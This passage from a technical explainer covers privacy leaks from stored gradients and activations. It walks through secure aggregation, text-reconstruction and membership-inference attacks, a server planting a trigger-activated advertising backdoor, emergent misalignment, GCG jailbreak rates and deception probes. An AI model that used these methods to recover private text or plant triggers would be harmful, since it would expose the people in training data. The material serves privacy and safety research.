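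This repair creates a new leak if C was only slow. When C's 5 arrives late, the server already knows C's pairwise masks and can work out that C holds 3. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a private mask, known only to that client, and distribute shares of its seed. If C's private mask is 20, C sends 25, and a server that removes the pairwise masks gets 23. For each client, the others release shares of its key if it dropped out or shares of its private mask's seed if it delivered its update, but never both.

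Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a server that follows the protocol learns only the sum of the honest clients' numbers, even if it colludes with fewer than t clients. But if B and C tell the server their numbers, it can still subtract them from the total of 6 to get A's. The more dropouts the protocol tolerates, the fewer colluding clients it can withstand. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the condition for the original protocol as N − D > T, where N is the number of clients, D the number that may drop out and T the number that may collude. Three hospitals can therefore tolerate one dropout and one colluder, but no more of either.

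A dishonest server could collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not. The stronger version of the protocol prevents this by making clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures. It also needs a trusted register of the clients' keys, because otherwise the server could create fake clients.

### Sums inside one developer's archive

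A single developer can do the equivalent of secure aggregation by storing only the gradient for each whole batch, and no gradients for individual examples or smaller groups. An auditor can still use a batch gradient to check an update. With plain gradient descent, anyone who has every checkpoint and the learning rate can also compute every batch gradient, even if the developer never saved them. In the toy model from the first section, the batch gradient is (1 − 1.14) / 0.01 = −14.

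Overlapping sums can reveal the gradients of individual documents. If a developer logs the summed gradient of a full batch and also the summed gradient of the same batch without one document, subtracting the second from the first gives that document's gradient.

In a federated project, the server should also delete the masked updates after each round. By then it has rebuilt the private masks of the clients that finished, so only the pairwise masks still protect their updates. Anyone who later steals a client's key can recompute that client's pairwise masks and recover its old update.

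### How SOMP separates mixed texts

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that a sum still reveals some information. In their keyboard example, the server may learn that at least one user in a group typed a certain word, but not which user. Li and Li (2026) recovered whole texts from summed gradients in *SOMP*. Their attacker is a passive server that sees one averaged gradient and can compute gradients at the same weights.

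The attack has three stages:

1. A transformer's attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, each with its own slice of the query matrix. The attacker splits the summed gradient into the same slices and measures how well every vocabulary token fits each one. A token that really occurred should fit many heads, while a wrong token may fit one by chance. The attacker ranks the tokens by this and by a pattern in another layer's gradient, then keeps the best 960 for a single text or 3,200 for sixteen or more.
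2. The attacker builds sentences from these tokens from left to right, as in DAGER, but also favours openings that read fluently. Penalties for repetition help to keep the candidates from all turning into one text.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of every candidate sentence and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the recorded one.

The third stage uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard technique. The attacker picks the candidate whose gradient best aligns with the recorded sum, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Suppose two texts have the gradients (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 3), so the archive contains their sum, (3, 1, 3). The attacker's list also includes a false candidate.

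| Candidate | Gradient | Alignment with the sum | Alignment with the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| True text 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| True text 2 | (2, −1, 3) | 3.74 | already chosen |
| False candidate | (2, 2, 0) | 2.83 | 2.12 |

At first, the false candidate looks better than the first true text. After the attacker subtracts the second text, the remainder is (1, 2, 0), and the first true text looks better. When Li and Li removed parts of the attack one at a time, removing this stage weakened the attack the most.

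They tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, using short sentences and longer film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. The table shows the results, in per cent, for film reviews on GPT-J-6B, averaged over 50 batches.

| Reviews in the sum | DAGER, ROUGE-1 | SOMP, ROUGE-1 | DAGER, ROUGE-2 | SOMP, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
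| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 | 39.2 | 73.5 |

SOMP scored only 11 points lower on single words and 23 lower on word pairs when given the summed gradients of eight reviews instead of the gradient of one. With sixteen reviews it scored 76.4, against 31.6 for DAGER. Li and Li label that score ROUGE-L, but their ROUGE-L figures for four and eight reviews are identical to their ROUGE-2 figures. They report that the attack still recovers meaningful text from sums of 128 reviews. On Qwen3-8B, the score for sixteen reviews was 83.5 in English and 72.8 in French.

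The batches may have been easier to recover than the 512-token limit suggests. DAGER should fail when a batch contains more tokens than the model's hidden width, which is 768 for GPT-2. Eight reviews of 100 tokens each would exceed that, yet DAGER scored 68.2 on ROUGE-1 with eight reviews on GPT-2. Either many of the texts were short or common words inflated the scores, and in both cases an attacker would recover less from full-length documents. Developers also train large models on batches of a thousand or more sequences, which are much larger than any in these experiments.

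Saving checkpoints less often does not necessarily protect the training data. Li and Li also let a client train for several passes over its data and gave the attacker only the total change in the weights. For short film-review sentences on GPT-2, the attacker's reconstructions scored 99.1 on ROUGE-1 after two passes and 95.7 after twenty.

### Where the attack fails

SOMP is sensitive to noise. With a single sentence on GPT-2, noise of σ = 0.0001 reduced ROUGE-1 to 26.7, and σ = 0.0005 reduced it to 9.6. TIGER scored 94.1 at σ = 0.0001, although on a different model and different texts. SOMP's sensitivity probably comes from its first stage, because a token dropped from the pool at that stage can't return later.

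The attack also needs a wide search. With eight reviews, the score was 79.3 when the attacker kept twelve partial sentences at each step, but 37.1 with only two. This is a minor obstacle, since a batch of sixteen reviews took between 11 and 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Reconstructions can also reverse a text's meaning. In one, "I cannot stay indifferent" to a director's films became "I cannot stay different".

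### Topics and membership

An attacker may not need the exact texts. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server used to plant hidden advertising in a question-answering model that several clients train together. The server extracts likely tokens from the gradients and uses another language model to write plausible questions and answers around them. It then trains the finished model on these texts, with advertisements added, so that a certain phrase triggers a recommendation for a particular clinic.

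Secure aggregation did not stop the attack. With gradients summed over four or six clients, the trigger worked in 98% to 100% of tests. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the trigger also worked 93% of the time when the server used invented medical dialogues and no gradients. The quality of the model's answers is better evidence. The invented dialogues reduced its score on ordinary medical questions from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10, whereas texts based on summed gradients left the score about as high as before. The server evidently learned from the sums what kind of material the clients held, but not what any patient wrote.

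A document's membership in a batch may be even harder to hide in a sum than its content. An attacker who suspects that a document was in the batch can skip SOMP's first two stages and measure how far the recorded sum extends along the document's gradient, the same check that confirms a guess from a noisy gradient. Suppose every gradient has length 1 and the directions are random. A document in the batch contributes 1 to the measurement, and the other documents add interference of about √(B/D), where B is the batch size and D is the number of weights. For 1,024 documents and a billion weights, the interference is about 0.001, so the document would be easy to detect.

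Unlike random gradients, real gradients from texts on similar subjects push the weights in similar directions. This increases the interference and can make an absent document look present. Still, the calculation shows that a large batch does not by itself guarantee safety against membership inference.

### What a sum hides from an auditor

If hospital B sends a poisoned value of −101 instead of −1, the sum drops from 6 to −94. The server can see that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. A careful attacker would choose a less obvious value. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that hiding the updates lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that testing the combined model may not expose the attack, partly because the server may have no suitable test data.

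Many standard defences against poisoning require access to individual updates. The median of 4, −1 and 3 is 3, and it is still 3 if −1 becomes −101, so poisoning would have little effect on a server that used medians. But the server can't compute a median from a sum. Assumpcao and Villas (2025) point out in *Fast, Private, and Protected* that secure aggregation rules out medians, trimmed means and direct checks of gradients for the same reason.

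Updates can be inspected in encrypted form, but it is easy to make mistakes. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found one in ShieldFL, a system in which two servers compare hidden gradients to find suspicious ones. ShieldFL added the same noise to every gradient. If the noise is 50, the three hospitals' numbers become 54, 49 and 53. Hospital B knows that its own number is −1, so it can calculate the noise and then the other two numbers.

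In Assumpcao and Villas's system, clients test the combined model on their own data and report the loss, so the server doesn't need individual updates. If the average loss rises by more than 25%, the server restores the last good checkpoint and lowers the reputation of every client in that round. Honest clients regain their reputation in later rounds, while an attacker keeps losing it. With 12 clients, one of which sent random noise, accuracy stayed near 80%, compared with about 60% for medians. The method catches only poison that clearly raises the loss, so a hidden trigger like the advertising one would probably go undetected.

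### Finding the poisoner with group tests

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory can pool blood samples and test each pool once. The server places the clients in overlapping groups (in the paper's example, five clients form two groups) and uses secure aggregation to get one sum per group. It then tests each sum for signs of poisoning, partly by measuring how well the resulting model performs on a small test set.

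| A + B + D | B + C + E | Likely poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | nobody |
| suspicious | clean | A or D |
| clean | suspicious | C or E |
| suspicious | suspicious | B, or one client from each group |

More groups narrow the choice further. Because the tests can be wrong, the server estimates how likely each client is to be a poisoner and excludes the most likely ones. If every group contains a poisoner, all the tests come back positive and the method flags everyone. In one of their main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues had 15 clients train an image classifier, and some of the clients had deliberately mislabelled their data. They report that the method missed few attackers and raised few false alarms, and that the attack succeeded much less often than under a defence based on a form of median.

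Revealing the group sums reduces privacy somewhat. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that clients get the same protection as in secure aggregation over r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. In the example, r is 3, so the five clients are protected only as well as three clients would be under secure aggregation.

This guarantee covers only the group sums. Suppose the five clients hold 4, −1, 3, 2 and 5, and the group sums are 5 and 7. If both groups pass and the server later requests the total of the same updates, 13, it can compute 5 + 7 − 13 = −1, which is B's number. The calculation of r therefore has to include every sum the server will see, or the server has to discard the tested updates and collect new ones.

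A developer could use the same idea to trace poisoned examples by storing gradient sums for groups of training texts. Group size matters more here than in a federation, where each client's update usually combines many examples already. SOMP recovered 94% of the words from sums of four reviews, so groups that small would give almost no protection. Groups of several hundred texts would be safer, but if one looked suspicious, the auditor would have several hundred texts to check. If the developer still has the original data, the auditor can recompute the per-example gradients for that group alone, without opening the rest of the archive.

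## Compressed gradient stores for tracing model behaviour to data

An auditor can use a summed gradient to detect that something harmful entered a batch, but not to identify the document. Tracing a behaviour to individual documents requires per-example gradients, which are too large to keep in full. For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient of one example takes 16 GB, so a million examples would take 16 million GB. Developers can instead build a gradient store, a database of compressed per-example gradients. The most compact recent method keeps less than 16 KB per example, so a million examples fit in the space of one full gradient.

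### How an influence score works

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. The auditor starts with a query, such as a harmful answer, and computes the gradient of the model's loss on it. Most large-scale methods then compare this gradient with the gradient of every training example. The standard score, called an influence function, goes back to work by Koh and Liang in 2017. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, write it as

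influence(i) = qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where q is the query's gradient, gᵢ is the gradient of training example i, and H is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. The gradients and the curvature all come from the finished model. A high score means that the model would probably have been less likely to give the answer if the developer had left example i out.

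Suppose a model has two weights. The query's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

| Training example | Gradient | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.5 |

High curvature means that the training loss rises steeply when the first weight moves, so leaving out one example would barely shift that weight. Dividing the query's gradient by the curvature corrects for this and gives (0.5, 1), which ranks B above A in influence. Without the correction, A seems more influential.

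In a real model the weights interact, so H has an entry for every pair of them. A billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate the curvature or ignore it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting estimates in *dattri-LLM*, a paper about a software library of the same name. They retrained GPT-2 with one training sequence left out, and repeated this for 50 sequences. Their best method predicted the effects of these removals on other texts with a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 is perfect agreement. The training set had only 512 sequences, so attribution in a large model may be less accurate.

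Influence functions also ignore the order of training, so they give two copies of a document the same score even if the model trained on one at the start and the other at the end. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes data value embeddings to correct this. Each embedding starts from the example's gradient at the step that used it, then subtracts what the model would have learned anyway from later, similar examples. An early document about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence only if few later documents cover the subject. In a model with 410 million weights, examples from the very beginning and the later part of training had the most influence on the final result.

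### Tracing lost safety behaviour

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can make the model more likely to give harmful answers when prompted for them, even when none of the new examples looks harmful. A filter that reads the examples may therefore miss the cause. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the gradients instead.

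The researchers first studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by how closely each sample's gradient matched those of the model's harmful answers. With gradients from a misaligned version of Mistral, a random insecure sample outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for a misaligned version of Qwen was 60.4%. With gradients from the original models, before fine-tuning on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. An auditor investigating this kind of failure would therefore need gradients from the misaligned model.

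The main experiment used Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Reddy and colleagues computed a compressed gradient for every example with a small Qwen model, which took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely, and trained several models on the rest. They then attacked each model with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

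| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | AI judge's worst 20% removed | Earlier gradient method | New gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative drop for Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0. The new method also gave the lowest success rate for a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful request over several turns, but the reductions were smaller, between 3 and 7 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

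These results show that the scores can pick out a harmful group of examples, but the scores are weaker evidence about any single example. The method removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that contains harmful requests, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal. It also removed many examples of a computer program crashing, and Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these cause the loss of safety. When they removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, the success rate against Llama 3.2 1B rose back to 39%. A document near the top of the list gives an auditor a lead, which the developer can test by retraining without that document or others like it.

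### From gigabytes to kilobytes

Most stores begin with a random projection. For each layer, the software multiplies the gradient on both sides by fixed random matrices, which can shrink a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers to one of 32 × 32. Each number in the smaller table is a random mixture of the original ones. Gradients that pointed in similar directions usually still do after the projection, which is all an influence score requires.

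In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress this smaller table again by approximating it as one column multiplied by one row, so the store keeps 32 + 32 numbers instead of 1,024. They found it better to use the saved space for a larger projection than for more columns and rows. In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoRIF took 7 seconds, while an older method took 211 seconds, 96% of it loading gradients. LoRIF's largest test used 3.8 million examples and a model with 70 billion weights. Reddy and colleagues used a simplified version that ignores curvature and keeps gradients from only the model's last four blocks, each containing several layers.

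Heo and colleagues' method, EOGP, compresses gradients to one bit per number. It first finds the directions in which the curvature-corrected training gradients vary most, and measures each gradient along them. It then keeps only the sign of each measurement and the average size of the measurements in each layer. If the measurements are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5), the store keeps the signs + − + − and the size 0.5, which anyone reading the store can expand to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

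| What the store keeps for one layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights | Size |
|---|---|
| Full gradient | 33.6 MB |
| Random projection to 32 × 32 | 2,048 bytes |
| LoRIF, one column and one row of 32 numbers | 128 bytes |
| EOGP, 2,048 signs and one size | 258 bytes |
| EOGP, 256 signs and one size | 34 bytes |

On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example predicted the results of retraining better than any rival compression method did with 1,536 KB. Retraining larger models many times would have taken too much computation, so Heo and colleagues instead measured how well those models' compressed scores agreed with uncompressed ones. For a model with 32 billion weights, 256 signs for each of its 448 layers take up 15.2 KB, compared with 62.4 GB for the full gradient. Even the version with 2,048 signs takes about a quarter of a second per example to build on one graphics processor, or about three days for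 a million examples.

### Whether a compressed entry can still reveal the text

A gradient shrunk by a factor of four million can still be large enough to hold the training text, because text takes up very little space. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a text of 512 tokens needs at most 8,704 bits, or about 1.1 KB. An EOGP entry of 15.2 KB has room for fourteen such texts. Real text needs even less because it is predictable. If a language model can narrow each token down to the equivalent of eight equally likely choices, the same text fits in 192 bytes.

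Size alone therefore does not rule out recovery, but recovery may still fail because much of an entry describes features that many texts share, or because an attacker has no practical way to search for the right text.

Compression defeats the subspace test, which needs more dimensions than tokens. A 32 × 32 projection has only 32 dimensions, so with a text of 32 tokens or more, every token in the vocabulary can pass. Gradient matching also has little information to use. In a model with 224 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, a LoRIF entry with 64 numbers per layer would contain 14,336 numbers. An attacker who adjusts the vectors of 512 tokens has about 2.1 million unknowns, so many wrong answers would match the entry exactly. The attacker would need a language model to pick out the plausible ones. These arguments follow from the formulas, and no experiment on an actual store has confirmed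 them.

A trained attack may work better. *Learning to Invert* (2022) trains a second model to reconstruct data from gradients. On both images and text, this attack worked despite pruning, added noise and compression that keeps only the sign of each entry. EOGP also keeps signs, but far fewer of them, so the result may not carry over. However, a compressed store makes the attack easier in one respect, because the attacker's model needs an input of only a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a full gradient. Anyone who has the original model and the projection can also create as many training examples as they like from public text.

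Compression also fails to hide personal traits from an attacker who adapts to it. In their study inferring people's sex from gradients, Li and colleagues pruned 99% of each gradient. The attack's advantage fell from 0.94 to zero when the attacker was unaware of the pruning, but only to 0.78 when the attacker had practised on pruned gradients. Keeping only the sign of each gradient value also failed against attackers who knew about it. Li and colleagues explain that storing fewer bits does not necessarily remove information about the sensitive trait.

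Another of their attackers, which reduced each gradient to measurements along 50 main directions, could still infer the trait at a noise level that had stopped an attacker using a cruder summary. EOGP chooses its directions in a similar way, so its entries may also preserve such traits well. However, the experiment used a small model and census records, and the attackers tried to infer a trait rather than recover text. Nobody appears to have published a direct attack on a gradient store, so its resistance to reconstruction is untested.

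### Stores that keep inputs and errors apart

Some stores save space by keeping a linear layer's input and error, which can be multiplied later to produce the gradient. In the earlier example, with the input (2, −1, 3) and the error (0.5, −0.2), this means storing five numbers instead of six. In a real layer, 8,192 numbers can replace 16.8 million for a single token. But this gives an attacker much more information, because the store contains the input itself and the attacker doesn't have to recover it by division.

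dattri-LLM can keep gradients in this form, and its storage rule favours doing so whenever it takes less space. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights without projection, that means any text shorter than 2,048 tokens. The store then contains the layer's input for every token, in order. An attacker can look up the first layer's inputs in the model's table of token vectors. Inputs to deeper layers are activations, which can also reveal the text.

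The embedding layer leaks the most, because its input is each token's number in the vocabulary. A store that keeps this input contains the text itself in a simple code. The dattri-LLM paper's example code for a standard training program records GPT-2's embedding layer, although the library's speed tests leave it out. Multiplying the two parts together would hide the order of the tokens but not which ones occurred, since only their rows of the gradient are non-zero. A developer can avoid this leak by leaving the embedding layer out of the store, as Heo and colleagues do.

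Wang and colleagues also separate inputs from errors, and for large models they multiply each by a random matrix. If a store keeps the projected inputs separately for every token, the projection gives little protection against someone who knows the matrix. In a model whose first-layer inputs contain no position information, the attacker can project every vocabulary token once and look up each stored vector in the results. Adding the tokens' contributions together prevents this and usually also saves space. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the combined form is smaller for any text longer than 32 tokens when the inputs and errors are reduced to 64 numbers each. LoRIF's columns and rows resemble inputs and errors, but the software computes them after adding up the tokens' contributions, so each combines information from the whole text.

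### Testing a suspected document

Even if nobody can reconstruct text from a store, an attacker may be able to check whether it contains a particular document. This works like confirming a guess from a full gradient, except the attacker also needs the projection to compute the suspected document's entry and must search the whole store for a match. If the gradients come from the finished model, as in EOGP, and the developer has published its weights, the attacker can download the model.

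A false match would be very unlikely. The 15.2 KB entry described above contains 114,688 signs. If the signs behaved like coin flips, an unrelated document would agree with a stored entry on about half of them, with a standard deviation of 169. The right document would agree on nearly all of them. Even if rounding changed 1% of the signs, the two cases would be more than 300 standard deviations apart. Real gradients are not coin flips, and documents on the same subject will agree on more than half of the signs, but the gap between half and 99% is wide. These figures are calculated, and no published experiment has measured how often such a search succeeds on a real store.

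The attacker does not need the exact document, because similar documents tend to have similar entries. Suppose a hospital uses a standard letter, and the attacker knows all of it except the patient's name and diagnosis. With 1,000 possible names and 500 possible diagnoses, the attacker has 500,000 versions to test. At the speed Heo and colleagues report for the 32-billion-weight model, computing all their entries would take about 34 hours on one graphics processor. The version whose entry best matches the stored one is probably the real letter, though compression may make two names hard to tell apart. The attack becomes much harder if the attacker doesn't know the rest of the letter, because the entry combines all the tokens and the attacker can't check them one at a time.

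An auditor can use the same test to look for unlicensed books or stolen records without reading the rest of the training data. A match would be strong evidence that the developer used the document, but finding no match proves little unless the auditor can confirm the store is complete, since a developer could leave out the entries for forbidden documents.

A developer can make the test harder by keeping the projection secret. This is difficult with a random projection, because a short seed determines the whole matrix and the developer may have used the default seed in public code. EOGP's matrices depend on the training gradients, so nobody can regenerate them from a seed. The matrices take up 481 GB for the largest model at 2,048 signs per layer. A thief who took the entries but not the matrices could not compute new entries. But an auditor needs the same matrices to compute queries, so the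 developer must either share them or run the queries for the auditor.

A secret projection is also weaker than encryption. If an attacker can match some entries to public documents, such as Wikipedia articles, each match reveals something about the projection. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the two random matrices contain 262,144 unknown numbers, and an uncompressed 32 × 32 entry gives 1,024 equations. By equation count alone, 256 known documents could be enough to work out the projection. LoRIF and EOGP entries reveal less per document, so the attacker would need more known documents.

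The index can leak whether a document was in the training data, even without any gradients. dattri-LLM files each entry under a hash, a short code computed from the example's tokens. Someone with a copy of the index can compute the hash of a suspected document and look it up, without the model or the projection. This finds only exact copies, since changing one token changes the hash completely. The developer can prevent such lookups by mixing a secret key into the hash.

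Another option is to keep the whole store private and show auditors only the scores for their queries. This could still reveal membership, because a training document often has a high influence on the model's loss on an identical document. Wang and colleagues queried GPT-2 with a copy of a training text about a military video game after each of three passes through the training data. The original text had the highest score after the second and third passes, but a text about the history of war ranked above it after the first. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so this ranking may be an unreliable test of membership for these models. Comparing entries directly avoids the problem if the attacker computes the new entry at the same weights as the stored one.

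## Stored activations

Besides gradients, a developer can store activations. In a transformer, every layer produces an activation vector for each token. For a text of 512 tokens and a model with a hidden width of 4,096, one layer's activations take up about 4 MB at two bytes per number. That is roughly two thousand times the size of the text, but far less than a full gradient. Some developers may store activations without having planned to, because a gradient store that keeps inputs and errors separately contains them.

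### What an auditor could learn from them

Auditors can run new tests on old activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that detects one property of the model's internal state from an activation. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) lists properties that researchers have detected with probes, including whether a model treats a statement as true and whether it is behaving deceptively. If someone invents a better deception probe in 2028, an auditor with activations from a 2026 training run can train that kind of probe on them without running the model again.

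Other tools use a second language model to describe an activation in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these tools and found that they often reveal little about the model under study. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the better tool answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3, the same score as an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the text. The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people in invented countries, and neither tool could read any of those facts from the model's activations.

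For questions like these, an auditor can learn nothing from activations that they couldn't learn from the text. Simple probes are less prone to this problem because they contain no knowledge of their own.

### Why different texts leave different activations

Layers of a transformer rescale and mix their inputs, so it was natural to assume that some of the text gets lost along the way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in decoders. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem states that, with probability one,

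s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where s and s′ are two texts, θ stands for the model's weights, and r is the last layer's activation at the last token. A single vector therefore identifies the whole text before it.

The proof fixes two texts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. With a single weight w, for example, the function might be (w² − 1)², which is zero only at 1 and −1. A random starting weight has zero probability of exactly equaling either value. Nikolaou and colleagues show that some choice of weights always separates the two texts, so the function is not zero everywhere. They also show that a gradient step can't move a region of weights with volume into the set where the two texts have identical activations.

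The theorem assumes a decoder with smooth components, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same vector. It also doesn't cover weights rounded to a few bits, because a rounded weight can equal a particular value by chance. Developers also usually train large models with more elaborate optimizers than the plain gradient descent in the proof.

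Such a theorem also leaves open how far apart the activations are. Two vectors that differ only in the twentieth decimal place would be useless to an attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion pairs from 100,000 texts and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. The table shows the smallest distance in three of the models.

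| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The researchers then took the ten texts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits did not cause collisions either. In all three models they compared, the closest pair was further apart after rounding.

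### Recovering a text token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SipIt, an attack that reconstructs a text from one layer's activations at every position. Like DAGER's attack on decoder gradients, it recovers the text from left to right.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, and each activation is a vector of two numbers. The archive contains three vectors for the text "Anna has measles", one for each token. An attacker runs each of the four tokens in the vocabulary through the model and compares the results with the stored vectors.

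| Token tried | Position 1 | Position 2, after "Anna" | Position 3, after "Anna has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | **(0.8, −0.3)** | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| has | (−0.2, 0.4) | **(0.1, 0.6)** | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| measles | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.4, −0.7) | **(−0.5, 0.9)** |
| mumps | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.3, −0.6) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Stored vector | (0.8, −0.3) | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0.9) |

Only "Anna" matches at the first position. The attacker keeps it, tries all four tokens after it, and finds "has", then finds "measles" in the third round. This takes at most 12 trials, the length of the text (3 tokens) times the size of the vocabulary (4 tokens).

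The attack tolerates small errors in the stored vectors. At the third position, the closest two candidates are "measles" and "mumps", which are 0.14 apart. An error smaller than 0.07, half that distance, can't make the wrong candidate look closer.

Trying tokens from a real vocabulary in random order is slow, so SipIt, like TIGER, adjusts a vector in place of the unknown token and tries the real tokens nearest to that vector first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error, averaging 28 seconds per text, compared with about 65 minutes in random order. It also recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, after trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

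Recovering ten tokens from Llama-3.1-8B took about nine minutes on one GPU. At that speed, a text of 512 tokens would take nearly eight hours, and a million such texts would take about 900 years. An attacker with a large archive would have to choose which documents to recover or use a faster method.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant that chooses a token only after the adjustable vector has stopped changing. Using GPT-2 Small's last layer, the variant exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token extracts from web pages. It recovered 97.5% when allowed twice as many steps and 10,000 candidate tokens at each position instead of 2,000. SipIt recovered all 100 extracts on which they compared the methods and was at least 27 times as fast.

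The variant most often missed common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which have many close neighbours among the model's token vectors. It recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. The parts of a record that most need protection may therefore be the easiest to recover.

Słowikowski and Majewski also found that an attacker can tell whether a recovery has worked. They ran the recovered tokens through the model and added up the differences between the resulting activations and the stored ones. By the end of the sequence, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by a factor of about ten billion. Domingo-Ferrer's objection that attackers cannot confirm their results therefore fails for activations, as it does for gradients, provided the attacker has the matching weights.

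Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores activations is handling the text itself and should have the same data-protection duties. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data. Even if that is right, activations could still be personal data.

### A decoder trained on public text

The experiment that most closely resembles the leak of a training archive is the activation inversion attack in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025). Some groups train a model across several computers, each of which holds a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next. Dai and colleagues assumed that one participant secretly records the activations it receives. This attacker does not interfere with training, sees activations at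 only one point in the model, and has no access to the other participants' weights.

The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker downloads the public model from which the fine-tuning started, runs public text through its early layers, and saves the resulting activations with the text.
2. The attacker trains a decoder on these pairs to turn activations back into text.
3. The attacker feeds the decoder the activations recorded during the private fine-tuning.

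A decoder trained only on the public model can also decode activations from the private fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes activations only slightly. Dai and colleagues compared the activations of the same text before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was close to 1 in early layers and above 0.5 in later ones.

Dai and colleagues attacked GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and Llama 3 8B. They split each model into six stages, placed the attacker at the third and used WikiText as the attacker's public text. To make the attack harder, they fine-tuned each model for five passes over the private data, which moved it further from the public version. The table gives ROUGE scores in per cent.

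| Private data | GPT2-XL, ROUGE-1 | GPT2-XL, ROUGE-2 | Bloom, ROUGE-1 | Bloom, ROUGE-2 | Llama 3, ROUGE-1 | Llama 3, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | 84 | 74 | 80 | 67 | 80 | 67 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | 95 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 88 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 92 | 85 | 91 | 83 | 88 | 78 |
| Mixed text (The Pile) | 98 | 95 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 93 |

ROUGE-L was never more than a point below ROUGE-1, so the words mostly came back in the right order. The personal records were randomly generated and describe no real people, but they show how often the attack recovers an entire item correctly.

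| Item | GPT2-XL | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100% | 95% |
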